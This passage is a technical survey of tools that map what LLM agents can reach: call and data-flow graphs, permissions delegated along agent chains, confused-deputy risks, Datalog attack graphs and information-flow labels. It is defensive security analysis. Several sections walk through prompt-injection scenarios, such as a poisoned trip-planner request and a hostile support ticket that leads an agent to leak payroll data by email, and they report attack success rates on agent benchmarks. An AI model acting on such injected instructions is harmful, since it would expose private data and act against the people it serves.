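
### Comparison with Agent-Wiz and Agentic Radar

Two older open-source tools also draw graphs of agent programs. SplxAI's *Introducing Agentic Radar* (2025) presents a scanner that shows how agents and tools connect and lists possible vulnerabilities. Repello's *Agent Wiz* uses a separate parser for each framework to extract agents, tool functions and transitions between agents. Both tools work mainly from the syntax tree, which represents the code's grammatical structure, and do not perform AgentFlow's alias resolution.

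Wang and colleagues ran all three on 60 projects, 20 each from OpenAI's kit, LangChain/LangGraph and CrewAI, chosen at random within size groups.

| | Agent-Wiz | Agentic Radar | AgentFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects analysed | 60 | 31 | 59 |
| Agents | 284 | 149 | 738 |
| Tools and other capabilities | 35 | 54 | 314 |
| Control-flow edges | 185 | 352 | 639 |
| Data-flow edges | none | none | 1,222 |

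AgentFlow timed out on one large project, while Agentic Radar failed on 29. The clearest difference is that AgentFlow found nine times as many tools as Agent-Wiz. This matters a lot for reachability because an analysis that misses a tool also misses what the agent can reach through it.

The advantage in control-flow edges is less clear. Agentic Radar found about 11.4 edges per project that it completed, and AgentFlow found about 10.8. But the projects that Agentic Radar completed may be unusual, and a few of them must account for most of its edges, because its median project has only two. The totals also don't show how many of the recovered nodes and edges are correct, so a tool could score well by reporting edges that don't exist.

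An inventory of AI components is of little use for computing what an agent can reach unless it also shows how the components connect. With only the inventory, a security team could confirm that a delete-records tool exists, but not which agent can call it. Several products generate such an inventory, called an "AI bill of materials". Wang and colleagues tried three of them on 100 projects. One, from Drako, found 194 tools and other capabilities but did not connect any of them to an agent. AgentFlow recovered 403 such connections in the 98 projects it finished analyzing.

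### What the audit found

To check the query's results, two of the researchers read the source code behind 100 of AgentFlow's reports. They confirmed 73 as real risks. Of the 27 false alarms, 25 had a valid path from the prompt to the tool, but AgentFlow had misclassified what the tool could do. Thirteen of these tools could read local files but not write or delete them, seven could only read from a database, and five were restricted calculators that AgentFlow had treated as general code execution.

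Of the 100 reports, 98 had a valid path, and most of the errors came from mislabeled tools rather than wrong edges. Some of these false alarms would be correct answers in the customer-support example, where the payroll table's owner wants to find a read-only query that returns salaries. Whether a report counts as a false alarm depends on which effects the reader cares about, so an extractor should keep the path and record separately whether the tool reads, writes or deletes.

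In the audit, the researchers also checked 100 agents that had privileged tools but no report, and found nine risks that AgentFlow had missed. The main causes were connections made in forms that AgentFlow's rules did not cover: developer-written functions that wrapped a command or several tools, tools attached to an agent at runtime, custom ways of passing work between agents, and LangGraph-specific ways of binding tools and data.

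The proportion of risks that AgentFlow finds depends on how many unreported agents there are, so nine misses in 100 does not mean that it finds 91%. For simplicity, the following examples assume that each report concerns one agent. If reported and unreported agents with privileged tools were equally common, AgentFlow would find 73 real risks for every nine it missed, or 89%. If there were ten unreported agents for every reported one, it would find 73 for every 90 it missed, or 45%.

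The nine misses matter more than the 27 false alarms for an "unreachable" verdict, because a missed connection produces no report and the agent looks the same as one that has no access.

### Agent products are outside AgentFlow's scope

None of these figures apply to Claude Code, OpenClaw or Hermes. Wang and colleagues explicitly exclude such general agent products, along with agents built in low-code services such as Dify and OpenAI's GPT Store. AgentFlow analyses only Python programs built with one of the five frameworks.

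This is a large exclusion. In a framework program, the developer usually names the agents and their tools in the source code. A product's code can be the same for every customer, but what each installation can reach depends on the user's settings, any MCP servers and skills they add, and the account it runs under. A coding agent with a shell can start any program its account is allowed to run. Even a perfect analysis of Claude Code's source would not show which databases one employee's copy can open.

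### Edges marked as possible

*Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) describes AgentSecGraph, which works in the opposite direction. AgentSecGraph first searches the code for operations that could affect security, such as running a command, writing a file or contacting another computer. It then builds a small graph around each operation, tracing values backwards to find out whether an agent's input may influence the operation.

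Cui's opening example has three tools that run the same command operation. The first passes the agent's input straight into the command. The second overwrites the input with a constant before running the command, so the agent can start the operation but cannot choose what it does. The third checks the input against a list of allowed values. A scanner that looked only for command execution would treat all three alike.

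The important edges have names that begin with "may", such as "may_data_depend_on" and "may_guard". These edges record evidence in the code that a value may influence an operation or that a check may restrict it. They don't prove that an attacker can reach the operation or that the check works.

AgentSecGraph found 23,866 candidate operations in 67 public repositories. It recovered evidence that an input may influence the operation for 9,821 of them, or 41%, and evidence of a possible safeguard for 13%. It found evidence of influence for 84% of file writes but only 1.9% of browser actions. The true rate for browser actions is presumably far higher, because an agent with a browser is meant to choose what to do in it. The tracing probably loses the connection between the input and the action.

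AgentFlow's edges also represent possible transfers rather than predicted ones, but a missing edge means something different in the two designs. AgentFlow aims to include every transfer that the program's structure permits, so a missing edge is supposed to mean that the transfer cannot happen. AgentSecGraph's tracing is deliberately local. In Python it follows values through nearby assignments and parameters, and in JavaScript and TypeScript it uses a weaker method based on the text of the code. This limited search found no evidence of influence for 14,045 operations, which does not rule influence out. Someone who applied the closed-world assumption to these results would conclude, without good reason, that more than half of the operations are free of influence.

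### Configuration files and live systems

AgentSecGraph's graphs can also record the privileges under which an operation runs, but the tool recovered none for any of the 23,866 operations. Cui explains that it uses only explicit evidence in the source code and does not infer a deployed program's identity or permissions. The edges from the service account to payroll represent such permissions. They come from a database grant, and the agent's source code may not mention the payroll table at all.

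Some tools therefore read deployment files along with the code. *Agent Audit* (Zhang and Nian, 2026) describes a tool that combines data-flow analysis of Python code with searches for credentials, parsing of configuration files and checks for risky privileges. On 22 test samples with 42 known vulnerabilities, the tool found 40 and raised six false alarms. It does well at finding known types of mistake, but a configuration file only names an account, so an analyst has to query the database or the cloud provider to list what the account can open.

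Querying a running system can reveal edges that are hard to recover from its code. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) notes that developers register MCP tools in many ways, some of them dynamic, so no single code pattern identifies them all. *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) describes a scanner that starts the server and records its response to the standard "tools/list" request. If the server does not start, the scanner uses the registrations in the source code instead. The live response is a better record of which tools the server offers at that moment, but it does not show their effects.

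Agentproof takes a similar shortcut for agents. It reads the workflow object the framework has built in memory instead of parsing source code, so variables in the tool lists already have their actual values. Xavier and colleagues also define a correct extraction as one in which every workflow step appears as a node, there are no extra nodes, and an edge exists exactly when the workflow permits that transition.

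Agentproof's extractors recovered every node and edge in 27 small examples. The examples are stubs, simplified stand-ins written for testing, and the paper acknowledges that the gap between these and real projects is unmeasured. Agentproof can check whether every path to a sensitive tool passes through a human approval step, by deleting the human steps and searching again for a path to the tool. But in LangGraph it recognizes a human step by the word "human" in the node's name, so an approval step with another name causes a false alarm. A node called "human_summary" that involved no person could have the worse effect of making an unguarded path look safe.

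### Analysis inside the tools

Even a correct edge from an agent to a tool doesn't show what the tool does, and the tool's description is unreliable. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) points out that a tool's description and code can disagree even without an attacker, and that agents choose tools based on their descriptions.

*Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues at Brown University, 2026) extends the analysis into the tool's code. It gives the example of a tool that is described only as writing text to a file, but whose code also sends the tool's name and the size of the text to a metrics service. For a company with secret source code, this undisclosed network connection may be a leak.

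The researchers first label each standard-library function that affects the outside world, such as by writing a file or opening a network connection, with its effect. A data-flow analysis then finds which labelled functions the tool can reach from its entry point, directly or through other functions. The result is a synopsis, a short list of effects and the inputs that influence them. For the file-writing tool, the synopsis has three lines: the path influences a file write, the content influences a file write, and the content influences a network write. In the graph of the example deployment, a synopsis supplies the edges that leave a tool's node.

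The synopsis cannot specify which file the tool will write, because the agent chooses the path at runtime. Adam and colleagues therefore add small sandboxes around individual operations, which check the actual path or address before allowing the operation. The static analysis verifies that the developer has used these sandboxes wherever the policy requires them.

A test of the prototype used a real MCP server written in Rust and three scenarios, each in an acceptable and an unacceptable version. Static analysis alone blocked all three unacceptable versions, but it also blocked one acceptable version, in which the agent wrote to permitted files. Combining static analysis with sandboxes gave the right result in all six cases, while a single fixed sandbox around the whole server gave the right result in three. These six replayed sessions show that the idea can work, but not how often it would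 fail across many tools.

The analysis also covers only code in the tool's own language. If a Rust tool starts a shell command, queries a database or calls a web service, the analysis cannot examine the code that handles the request, so it has to assume a broad effect. For run-query, it could establish that the tool sends queries to a database, but not that the account can read payroll. Many tools are written in Python or JavaScript, where Adam and colleagues expect soundness to be much harder to achieve and false rejections to be more common.

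An alternative to reading a tool's code is to run the tool and watch what it does. In *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities*, Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026) built an auditor that does both. Its static part searches Python code and tool descriptions for keywords and patterns that suggest what a tool can do, such as a call that starts another program. Its dynamic part runs the server in an isolated container, sends it malicious inputs, and records the files it opens, the commands it starts and the network connections it makes.

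On nine deliberately vulnerable servers, the static part caught two and the sandboxed runs caught all nine. The static part caught both Python servers but missed all seven JavaScript servers because it cannot analyse JavaScript. *Unsafe by Flow* (2026) describes a static analyser that covers JavaScript as well as Python and TypeScript, and applies it to 15,452 repositories of MCP servers. The static part's low score therefore reflects a missing feature in one tool more than a limit of static analysis.

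The nine-out-of-nine result also calls for caution because the test set contained no safe servers, so a program that flagged everything would have scored the same. Five of the JavaScript servers received the same risk score, 60.7, although their flaws ranged from outdated packages to a misleading name. The monitor probably detected the same general behaviour in all five rather than each particular flaw.

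Even with better detection, sandboxed runs could not show that a tool will never open a file or make a connection under other inputs. A sandbox with test credentials would also show that run-query connects to a database, but not what the production account can read. The edges a run records are real, but they give only a lower limit on the tool's reach, and showing that something is unreachable requires an upper limit.

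### What would make the graph an over-approximation

To be an over-approximation, an extracted graph must include every real connection. This requires the extractor to find every agent, tool, account and resource, including those in other teams' repositories. If it can't determine what a line of code does, it must add every edge the line could create. It must also assume that a remote server can do anything the server's credentials allow. Finally, the company must be running the same code and configuration that the extractor read.

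How the extractor handles code it cannot interpret has the largest effect on the results. Suppose such code builds the operations agent's tool list. If the extractor skips the list, it omits the edges to send-email and run-query, and the intake agent's reachable set shrinks from eight nodes to three. The report would then wrongly show that the intake agent cannot reach payroll. A cautious extractor would instead add edges from the operations agent to all four tools in the deployment. This would keep payroll in the reachable set and add one false alarm, delete-records, for a total of nine nodes.

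*NoCFG* (2021), which presents another call-graph method for Python, observes that a graph connecting every function to every other is automatically sound. Such a graph is useless. For the example deployment, it would have 110 edges, and the payroll table's owner would learn only that everything can reach the table. The paper also proves that its own method is sound, but in tests the method still missed edges because it did not support reflection, in which a program looks up a function by name while running. Agent frameworks do much the same when they turn a tool name from the model into a call.

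No tool described here guarantees an over-approximation of a whole deployment. AgentFlow includes every handoff and tool call that a recognized declaration lets the model choose, but an unrecognized declaration may produce no edge. Agentproof's checks are proven correct for the extracted graph, but the proofs assume that the graph matches the program. The analysis by Adam and colleagues comes closest, because it treats unknown low-level operations as broad effects or rejects them. Its guarantee still covers only one tool at a time and depends on correct labels for library functions.

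An analyst can get a safer graph by merging the edges from several extractors with those seen in live runs. The merged graph can still lack edges, so the extractor should also report every tool list, handoff and server it could not resolve. *When Static Reachability Says No* describes a study of a large industrial Java project in which adding call edges for the language's dynamic features showed that some software packages that had looked unused were in use. The study supports reporting more than a yes or no. For an agent, a useful report would distinguish "no path, and every declaration resolved" from "no path found, but the operations agent's tool list is unknown".

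## Permissions along the chain, and access that needs several things at once

A reachable set shows that a chain of calls can end at a database, but not what the last call can do there. An agent that can change a customer's address has more power than one that can only read it, and an agent that delegates a task may pass on only some of its rights. The computation can account for these differences if it records a set of rights for each node instead of just whether the node is reachable.

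### Rights that shrink along the chain

Give every edge a scope, scope(u, v), which is the set of rights that u may pass to v. Let own(v) be the rights that v holds whoever calls it. Then

rights(v) = own(v) ∪ ⋃ (rights(u) ∩ scope(u, v))

where the large union runs over all edges from some u to v. A right arrives at v if at least one caller holds it and the edge lets it through.

Attenuation is the rule that a delegate receives no more rights than the delegator holds. In the formula, own(v) is therefore empty for every node except the one where the analysis starts. Suppose the intake agent starts a ticket with three rights: search tickets, read customers and send email.

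| Edge | Scope | Rights that arrive |
|---|---|---|
| intake agent → ticket-search | search tickets | search tickets |
| intake agent → operations agent | read customers, send email | read customers, send email |
| operations agent → send-email | send email | send email |
| operations agent → run-query | read customers, write customers, read payroll | read customers |

The scope of the last edge includes payroll, but the operations agent has no payroll rights to pass on. A query that runs with the caller's delegated rights can therefore only read customers.

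The same iteration as before finds these sets, starting with no rights at any node. Union and intersection with a fixed scope are monotone, so a least fixed point exists. With eleven nodes and six rights (the five in the table and the right to delete records), the iteration makes at most 66 changes, because each node can gain each right only once. An analyst can also treat each right separately, by keeping only the edges whose scope includes it and running an ordinary reachability search from the nodes that own it.

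Under attenuation, no node can end up with a right the intake agent lacked at the start, however many handoffs or loops the graph contains. As before, only the least fixed point guarantees this, because in other solutions the archive and cleanup agents could each give the other the right to delete records.

### The confused deputy

In the example deployment, however, run-query logs in with the service account instead of using its caller's rights. Suppose the account can read both data stores and write to the customer database. Then own(run-query) contains read customers, write customers and read payroll, and the tool has all three rights whoever calls it. The intake agent's starting rights no longer limit what a ticket can trigger.

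Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. A deputy is a program that acts for others using its own authority, and it is confused when a caller with less authority gets it to do something the caller could not do directly. Here, a hostile ticket could lead the operations agent to request salaries, and run-query would fetch them. Neither the agent nor the tool would break a rule, because the database checks only the service account.

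The analyst finds everything a ticket can cause by collecting the rights of all nodes in the intake agent's reachable set. Once tools have rights of their own, including unreachable nodes would wrongly add the right to delete records, which belongs to a tool the intake agent cannot reach.

### Required permissions in Java

*Access Rights Analysis for Java* (Koved, Kershenbaum and Pistoia, 2001), by researchers at IBM, addresses the related problem of computing, before a program runs, which permissions it needs. Developers usually ran the program, noted which operations Java refused, granted more permissions and tried again. Their tests missed some paths through the code, so programs failed later in use. Other developers avoided these failures by granting far more permissions than their programs needed.

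Java's access check normally covers every method in the current chain of calls, so a method needs all the permissions that the methods it calls need. Koved and colleagues write this as

RP(n) = CP(n) ∪ ⋃ RP(s)

where RP(n) is the set of permissions that method n requires, CP(n) is any permission checked at n itself, and the union covers every method s that n can reach. The analysis starts at the checks and works backwards to a fixed point.

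Java also has a doPrivileged operation, which lets a method use its own permissions without requiring its callers to have them. The analysis therefore doesn't pass a requirement back beyond the method that invokes doPrivileged. A service account has the same effect. A list of the rights the intake agent needs would omit payroll, although the agent can reach it. Where tools log in with their own accounts, a short list of required permissions is therefore poor evidence of limited access.

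The basic Java analysis sometimes overstated the permissions that callers needed. When two callers opened different files through the same library method, it merged the two permissions and reported that each caller needed both. This false alarm is tolerable for a reachability question, but the IBM tool also generated security policies, in which every unnecessary requirement would become an unnecessary grant. The researchers reduced the problem by tracking where the program created each permission, and the analysis still gave usable results on more than 20,000 classes.

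The formula for agents' rights merges callers in the same way. If a finance agent may pass "read payroll" to run-query, the union at run-query includes that right, even though a query run for the intake agent would not have it. Computing the rights separately for each starting agent removes this error.

### Two rules for limiting a delegate

Muruaga proposes narrowing an agent's rights at every handoff. Software outside the model keeps only the resources, types of action and classes of data that are permitted to the delegator and within the limits for the delegate's role. It also merges the delegator's and delegate's lists of prohibited combinations, so a handoff can only remove permissions and add prohibitions.

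Under the resulting theorem, Blast Radius Monotonicity, the resources a delegate can affect within its remaining risk budget are always a subset of those its delegator can affect within its own. The proof requires that what the delegator has already spent counts against the delegate's budget; otherwise, an agent close to its limit could get a fresh budget by delegating. The software gave the expected result in 99 test scenarios with chains of two to eight delegations, which is evidence that the code follows the rules.

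The theorem covers the scopes the system records for each agent, not the account a tool uses. Muruaga leaves checking each call's parameters to other systems. If run-query kept its service account and nothing inspected the query text, a call recorded as reading customers could still read payroll.

*Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) goes further by considering everyone who influenced an action, whether or not they called the agent. It defines privilege escalation as an action influenced by at least one person or agent who had no permission to perform it. In its example, Ava asks an agent to update a customer record with a status from Ben's report. Ben's text determines what the agent writes, so the update may proceed only if both Ava and Ben have permission to make it. Each additional influence can reduce the agent's authority but cannot increase it.

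This rule would prevent the confused deputy problem because it would take the ticket author's permissions into account even when the service account was allowed to run the query. The system has to apply the rule outside the model, because the same sentence could come from someone with or without permission, and a defence based only on the text would have to treat both cases alike.

The protection depends on an accurate record of every input that influenced the model, including any that affected which tool it chose. The confinement theorem also assumes that every action passes through the check, that the check uses current permissions, and that the action carried out is the one approved. Delegation is in the formal specification but is not active at runtime. The published runs on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on tool-using agents, only read data, so they provide no evidence about blocking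 harmful actions.

At a support desk, the rule would also deny ordinary lookups unless customers had finer permissions, such as access to their own records. A customer influences almost everything that happens to a ticket, and few companies let customers query the customer database. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt suggest that an agent could sometimes act before reading the input that restricts its permissions, but a support agent has to read the ticket first. They make no claim about how many useful tasks the rule would still allow.

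They also leave it to separate policy to handle the case where two people each have permission for what they do but together cause harm. Checking permissions one action at a time cannot settle this case.

### Requirements with several conditions

Leaking payroll takes both access to the payroll table and an outgoing channel. As a rule, this is

payroll table ∧ send-email → payroll leak

where ∧ means "and". A rule of this form, "if all these, then that", is a Horn clause. It can have any number of conditions, but only one conclusion and no "not". An ordinary edge is a Horn clause with one condition, and a start node is one with no conditions.

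The function for a set of rules R is

F_R(X) = A ∪ {v : some rule S → v has all its conditions S in X}

If X is a subset of Y, any rule that has all its conditions in X also has all its conditions in Y. F_R is therefore monotone, so it still has a least fixed point, which we can find by applying F_R repeatedly from the empty set. In the example, the fifth application produces a set containing both send-email and the payroll table, so the sixth adds the leak. The seventh changes nothing.

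Following single edges would wrongly derive the leak from either condition alone. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) avoids this by adding a counter for each rule to the worklist algorithm, starting at the rule's number of conditions. Whenever the algorithm takes a node off the worklist, it subtracts one from the counter of every rule that has the node as a condition. When a counter reaches zero, the algorithm adds the rule's conclusion to the found set and the worklist, unless it was already found.

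The leak rule's counter starts at two, falls to one when the algorithm processes send-email, and reaches zero when it processes the payroll table. Each node enters the worklist at most once, so the algorithm never counts a condition twice. For n nodes and m rules with at most k conditions each, the running time is O(n + mk), which is still proportional to the size of the input.

A rule with "not" could break this result. For example, if a leak required payroll access, email and the absence of an approval step, adding an approval step would remove the leak from the output, so the function would no longer be monotone.

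The leak rule is also cautious, in that it can flag a leak that isn't possible. It checks that the same starting agent can trigger both parts, but not that the salaries ever reach the agent that writes the email.

### Agent applications written as rules

Datalog is a language for rules of this kind. Its rules can contain variables, so one rule can cover every agent in a deployment. MulVAL, an open-source security tool, uses Datalog to work out how an attacker could move through a network. Soeiro, Robert and Zacchiroli (2025) explain in *Finding Software Supply Chain Attack Paths with Logical Attack Graphs* that MulVAL represents the state of the system as facts and the attacker's behaviour as rules. It can show which facts and rules lead to each compromise, much as recorded predecessors show a path in a graph.

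*ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) extends MulVAL to agent applications. Its facts record which agents receive user input, which pass work to each other, which contact outside systems, and which language model each agent uses. Other facts record each model's known vulnerabilities and any missing safeguards.

One test application is a trip planner with three agents: one extracts the city from a request, one researches it online, and one writes the itinerary. The attacker adds an instruction to consult a particular website, where hidden text promotes a dangerous location. ATAG derives the attack in three steps:

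- The city agent is open to prompt injection (hostile instructions in its input) because it receives user input, its model has a known weakness, and nothing filters the input.
- The research agent can then misuse its web access because a vulnerable agent passes work to it, its own model has a known weakness, and it can contact the internet.
- The itinerary agent can give the user false information because it produces the final output, receives work from the compromised research agent, and uses a model that malicious web content can manipulate.

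Every condition in a step must hold, so removing any one blocks that step. The same approach reproduced an attack on an email assistant with five agents. Gandhi and colleagues wrote the rules for these attack scenarios, so the two case studies show that Datalog can express the attacks, but not that ATAG would discover others. Their vulnerability database had only 44 records, drawn from three papers and their own experiments, and a model without a record would appear to have no weaknesses.

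ATAG's encoding of safeguards creates a similar risk. It records a missing safeguard as a fact, such as "the city agent lacks input filtering", so the rules don't need "not" and stay monotone. But under the closed-world assumption, an agent counts as protected unless someone has recorded that its safeguard is missing. A more cautious encoding would treat the safeguard as missing until someone confirmed it was in place.

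Small errors in the facts can also hide an attack. The trip planner's facts, as printed, sometimes shorten the research agent's name from "travelResearch" to "travelRsrch", perhaps to save space. A Datalog program would treat these as two agents, so no single agent would both receive work from the city agent and have internet access, and the attack would be missing from the results.

Unnecessary conditions have the same effect. ATAG's rule for data leakage in the email assistant has ten conditions, including that the attacker has already extracted an agent's internal instructions. In the test attack, this step helped the attacker learn how the system worked. An attacker who correctly guessed how it worked could skip the step, but the rule would then not derive the leak.

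### Two safe agents that are unsafe together

In March 2026, Spera proved that two agents can each be unable to reach a forbidden result and yet reach it together. Write cl(A) for the closure of A, which is everything the rules derive from A, including A itself. The proof uses three nodes, u₁, u₂ and f, and one rule, u₁ ∧ u₂ → f, where f is forbidden:

- cl({u₁}) = {u₁}, so an agent with only u₁ is safe.
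- cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, so an agent with only u₂ is safe.
- cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}, so the two together are unsafe.

Suppose the company replaced its operations agent with a query agent that can read payroll and a mail agent that can send email. Separate reviews would find that neither agent could leak salaries on its own. But the two could leak them together if they later worked on the same task and could share results. The theorem assumes they can share results, since it pools everything the two agents have.

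This cannot happen in a plain graph, where two agents together reach only what one or the other reaches alone. Adding an ordinary node to represent "both u₁ and u₂" doesn't help, because a search that follows edges would reach that node from either one. The node would have to be reachable only once all its inputs are reached, and that rule is a Horn clause.

Spera acknowledges that logicians and security researchers already knew the underlying fact. A second paper, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026), shows that the framework is equivalent to Datalog without variables, and that the theorem follows from a single rule with two conditions. The result matters in practice because a company that approves each agent separately has not checked the rules whose conditions are spread across several agents.

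### How common joint requirements are

Spera looked for joint requirements in 900 trajectories (records of multi-step tool use) from two public benchmarks and reported finding them in 383, or 42.6%. The share was 47.4% for ToolBench and 36.5% for TaskBench.

The labels for ToolBench came mostly from an automatic rule, which marks a joint requirement when a trajectory includes a capability that single-condition rules could not have produced from the other capabilities present. Two people also labelled a 10% sample by hand. Their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, but this doesn't measure the accuracy of the automatic rule. If the analysis missed a single-condition rule, it could mistake an ordinary dependency for a joint one and inflate the percentage.

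TaskBench supplies its own graph of which tools depend on which, so its lower figure of 36.5% is probably more reliable. The March 2026 version of the paper still lists results for two more benchmarks, AgentBench and Gorilla, as "pending". Their task specifications or annotations would allow a check of the labelling rule. Spera's Datalog paper attributes the 42.6% to a telecommunications deployment with 12 capabilities, but the original paper's figures for the two benchmarks already measured combine to give exactly this percentage.

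The 42.6% figure measures how often ordinary tasks combine several inputs, such as when a travel agent needs both flight and hotel prices to find the cheapest trip. Most such combinations are harmless. The result supports using rules with several conditions, but it does not show that 42.6% of agent systems contain a dangerous combination.

### A claim of diminishing returns that fails

The same paper claims that closure gain is submodular, meaning that it shows diminishing returns. Closure gain is the number of nodes that become reachable when an agent with capabilities A also acquires B:

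f(B) = |cl(A ∪ B)| − |cl(A)|

The paper's own three-node example shows that f is not submodular. If it were, a new capability would never add more to a larger collection than to a smaller one inside it. Starting from nothing, u₁ and u₂ each add one node alone, but together they add three, so u₂ adds two nodes once u₁ has been acquired.

The proof relies on a theorem about rank functions, but the size of a closure does not generally behave like a rank. In fact, submodularity would rule out the paper's main theorem. Let X and Y be closed sets, to which the rules add nothing. Their intersection is also closed, so submodularity would require

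|X| + |Y| ≥ |cl(X ∪ Y)| + |X ∩ Y|

The left side always equals |X ∪ Y| + |X ∩ Y|, so the inequality holds only if cl(X ∪ Y) is no larger than X ∪ Y, meaning that combining two closed sets never produces anything new. Closure gain is submodular in plain graphs, but not where two agents that are each safe alone can be unsafe together.

The error affects the paper's guarantee that a greedy method, which acquires whichever capability adds most at each step, achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible gain. Suppose that u₁ and u₂ together unlock 98 other capabilities, while a₁ and a₂ each unlock one. With two acquisitions allowed, the greedy method chooses a₁ and a₂ for a total gain of 4, whereas choosing u₁ and u₂ would give 100.

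*Safety as Computation* (2026), a later paper that uses the framework, repeats the incorrect claim. The counter algorithm and the theorem about combining safe agents do not depend on that claim, so both are still valid.

### Finding and prohibiting dangerous combinations

Joint requirements complicate the payroll table owner's backward search. In a plain graph, the owner needs only a list of nodes that lead to the table. With joint requirements, the owner needs a list of minimal unsafe sets, which are combinations that lead to the forbidden result but become safe if any one member is removed. For the payroll leak, the intake agent and the operations agent are each unsafe alone, since each can reach both parts of the leak. Send-email is unsafe when combined with any one of run-query, the service account or the payroll table. The only other minimal unsafe set is the leak itself.

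Spera claims that checking whether a given set is minimal and unsafe is coNP-complete, which would mean that no fast general method exists unless P = NP. This is also wrong, because the counter algorithm can check this quickly. The analyst runs it once on the whole set and once with each member left out, so a set of ten members needs eleven runs. Listing all the minimal unsafe sets is harder, because there may be too many. If a result has 20 conditions and two different capabilities can satisfy each one, there are 2²⁰ such sets, or more than a million.

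Muruaga instead uses a short, hand-written list of prohibited pairs of action types. The system records the types of action an agent takes in a session and denies any action that would complete a pair on the list. For example, an agent that has read confidential data can no longer send external messages. The Composition Soundness theorem shows that no forbidden outcome can occur if every such outcome requires some pair on the list, the list stays fixed during the session, and the system checks actions one at a time. Without the last condition, two agents could each perform half of a pair at the same time.

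In tests on InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 attacks, the complete list blocked all 544 attempts to steal data, but 39.9% of them succeeded when one pair was removed. The complete list let through 60.4% of the attacks that cause direct harm, mainly because these need only one permitted action and so never form a pair. The tests checked the attackers' prescribed tool calls against the rules, without a model choosing what to do.

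On AgentDojo, Muruaga inserted the attacker's call into 609 runs, as if the attacker controlled the model. The full system, which also checks whether an action fits the user's stated task, stopped every attempt to send data out. Eighteen other attacks succeeded. In four, the agent deleted a file because the list did not include reading followed by deleting. In the other 14, the harmful action was of the same type as the user's task.

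Prohibiting pairs of actions also misses attacks that need three steps. An agent could read a document, write its contents elsewhere and then send that copy internally, without completing any prohibited pair. The system can catch this by prohibiting ordered sequences of three or more actions, but it doesn't keep its history after a session ends, so an attacker can avoid detection by reading in one session and sending in another.

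*Unsafe Only in Combination* focuses on three conditions that are especially dangerous together: untrusted text, private data and an outgoing channel. Its benchmark estimates how far the risk of a combination exceeds the sum of the separate risks. Its defence gives each dangerous combination a weight and searches for the least disruptive change that makes a tool call safe. In the main results, the defence reduced the share of successful attacks from 27.03% to 1.18%.

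Prohibiting combinations also blocks useful work. A rule against sending email after reading confidential data applies even when the email contains none of that data. Across 949 AgentDojo runs, Muruaga's system lowered the share of completed user tasks by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve high-impact actions.

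## Following data through the language model

The payroll-leak rule checked whether one agent could trigger both a payroll query and an email, but not whether salaries from the query could end up in the email. "Which data can this agent reach?" can mean which data the agent can read, or where those data can go afterwards.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* separates two graphs that correspond to the two meanings. An authority graph records who holds rights and who passed them to whom. A provenance graph records where content such as instructions, documents, memory and tool outputs came from and where it can flow. Tools appear in both graphs because an agent needs permission to call a tool, and the tool may return text written by an outsider. Deciding whether to allow an email requires both graphs. The authority graph shows whether the operations agent may send it, and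 the provenance graph shows whether a customer's ticket could have prompted it.

### The edge back from a tool

The model writes each tool call from its context, which includes the results of earlier calls, so any result may influence any later call. Each call edge from an agent to a tool therefore implies a data edge from the tool back to the agent.

The table shows where data can move in the example, assuming the service account can write to the customer database but only read payroll. It omits the two unused agents and the service account, which grants access but carries no data.

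| From | Data can move to |
|---|---|
| payroll table | run-query |
| customer database | run-query |
| run-query | customer database, operations agent |
| operations agent | run-query, send-email, intake agent |
| intake agent | operations agent, ticket-search |
| ticket-search | intake agent |
| send-email | operations agent |

In the call graph, the payroll table has no outgoing edges, and neither run-query nor send-email calls the other. In the data graph, salaries can move from the payroll table to run-query, then to the operations agent and on to send-email. The worklist algorithm, started at payroll, finds all seven nodes in the table. Salaries could also end up in the customer database, or in a search term after a handoff back to the intake agent.

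A backward search from send-email for what can influence an email finds ticket-search. A hostile ticket could therefore affect who receives the email and what it says. AgentFlow's prompt-to-tool query searched for this kind of influence, but started from prompts instead of tool results.

The data graph can also rule out a leak that the leak rule flags. Suppose the company moved send-email to the intake agent and removed the operations agent's handoff back to it. The intake agent could still trigger both a payroll query and an email, so the rule would still derive a leak. But the salaries would stop at the operations agent, as long as the two agents shared no memory. If the developer wrapped the operations agent as a tool instead, its answer would return to the intake agent, and the leak would be possible again.

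### When every response inherits every label

The search assumes that anything in the context can influence any later call. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes Fides, a system that can apply this assumption while an agent runs. Each message has a label for how sensitive or trustworthy it is. If the messages and tool declarations given to the model have labels ℓ₁, …, ℓₖ, the response gets the label

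ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₖ

where ⊔, called the join, gives the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as those it combines. With only the labels "public" and "payroll", one payroll message makes the whole response "payroll".

Giving the model's output every label from the data it has read is sound, but it blocks a lot of harmless work, a problem security researchers call label creep. Once the operations agent has read a salary, everything it writes in that conversation has the payroll label. A rule against emailing payroll data would then stop the agent from emailing a customer to say that a ticket is closed.

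Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) show in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* that the way agents are connected affects how fast labels spread. They simulated tasks of 20 tool calls, without a language model, and measured the share of calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one. In their baseline, agents connect directly whenever one needs another's results. With five agents and four sensitive calls, the share was about five percentage points above the baseline when all messages passed through a central agent, and about three points above it when the agents were connected in a ring. An agent that relays sensitive text keeps the label, which can then spread to whatever that agent handles later.

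Connecting every agent to every other matched the baseline. This is the worst layout for reachability, but messages in an actual run pass through fewer agents. Using more agents, or giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them, also slowed the spread. Neither stopped it, and in densely connected systems the number of connections to monitor grew with the square of the number of agents. Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need declassification, a controlled way to lower a label.

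Other proposals label more selectively. The Fides paper describes one that finds the messages that influenced a response and regenerates the response from those messages alone, so that the response needs only their labels. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) discusses labels that estimate how much information an output carries about each input. It also identifies the unsolved problem of deciding which parts of a model's context to label and track separately.

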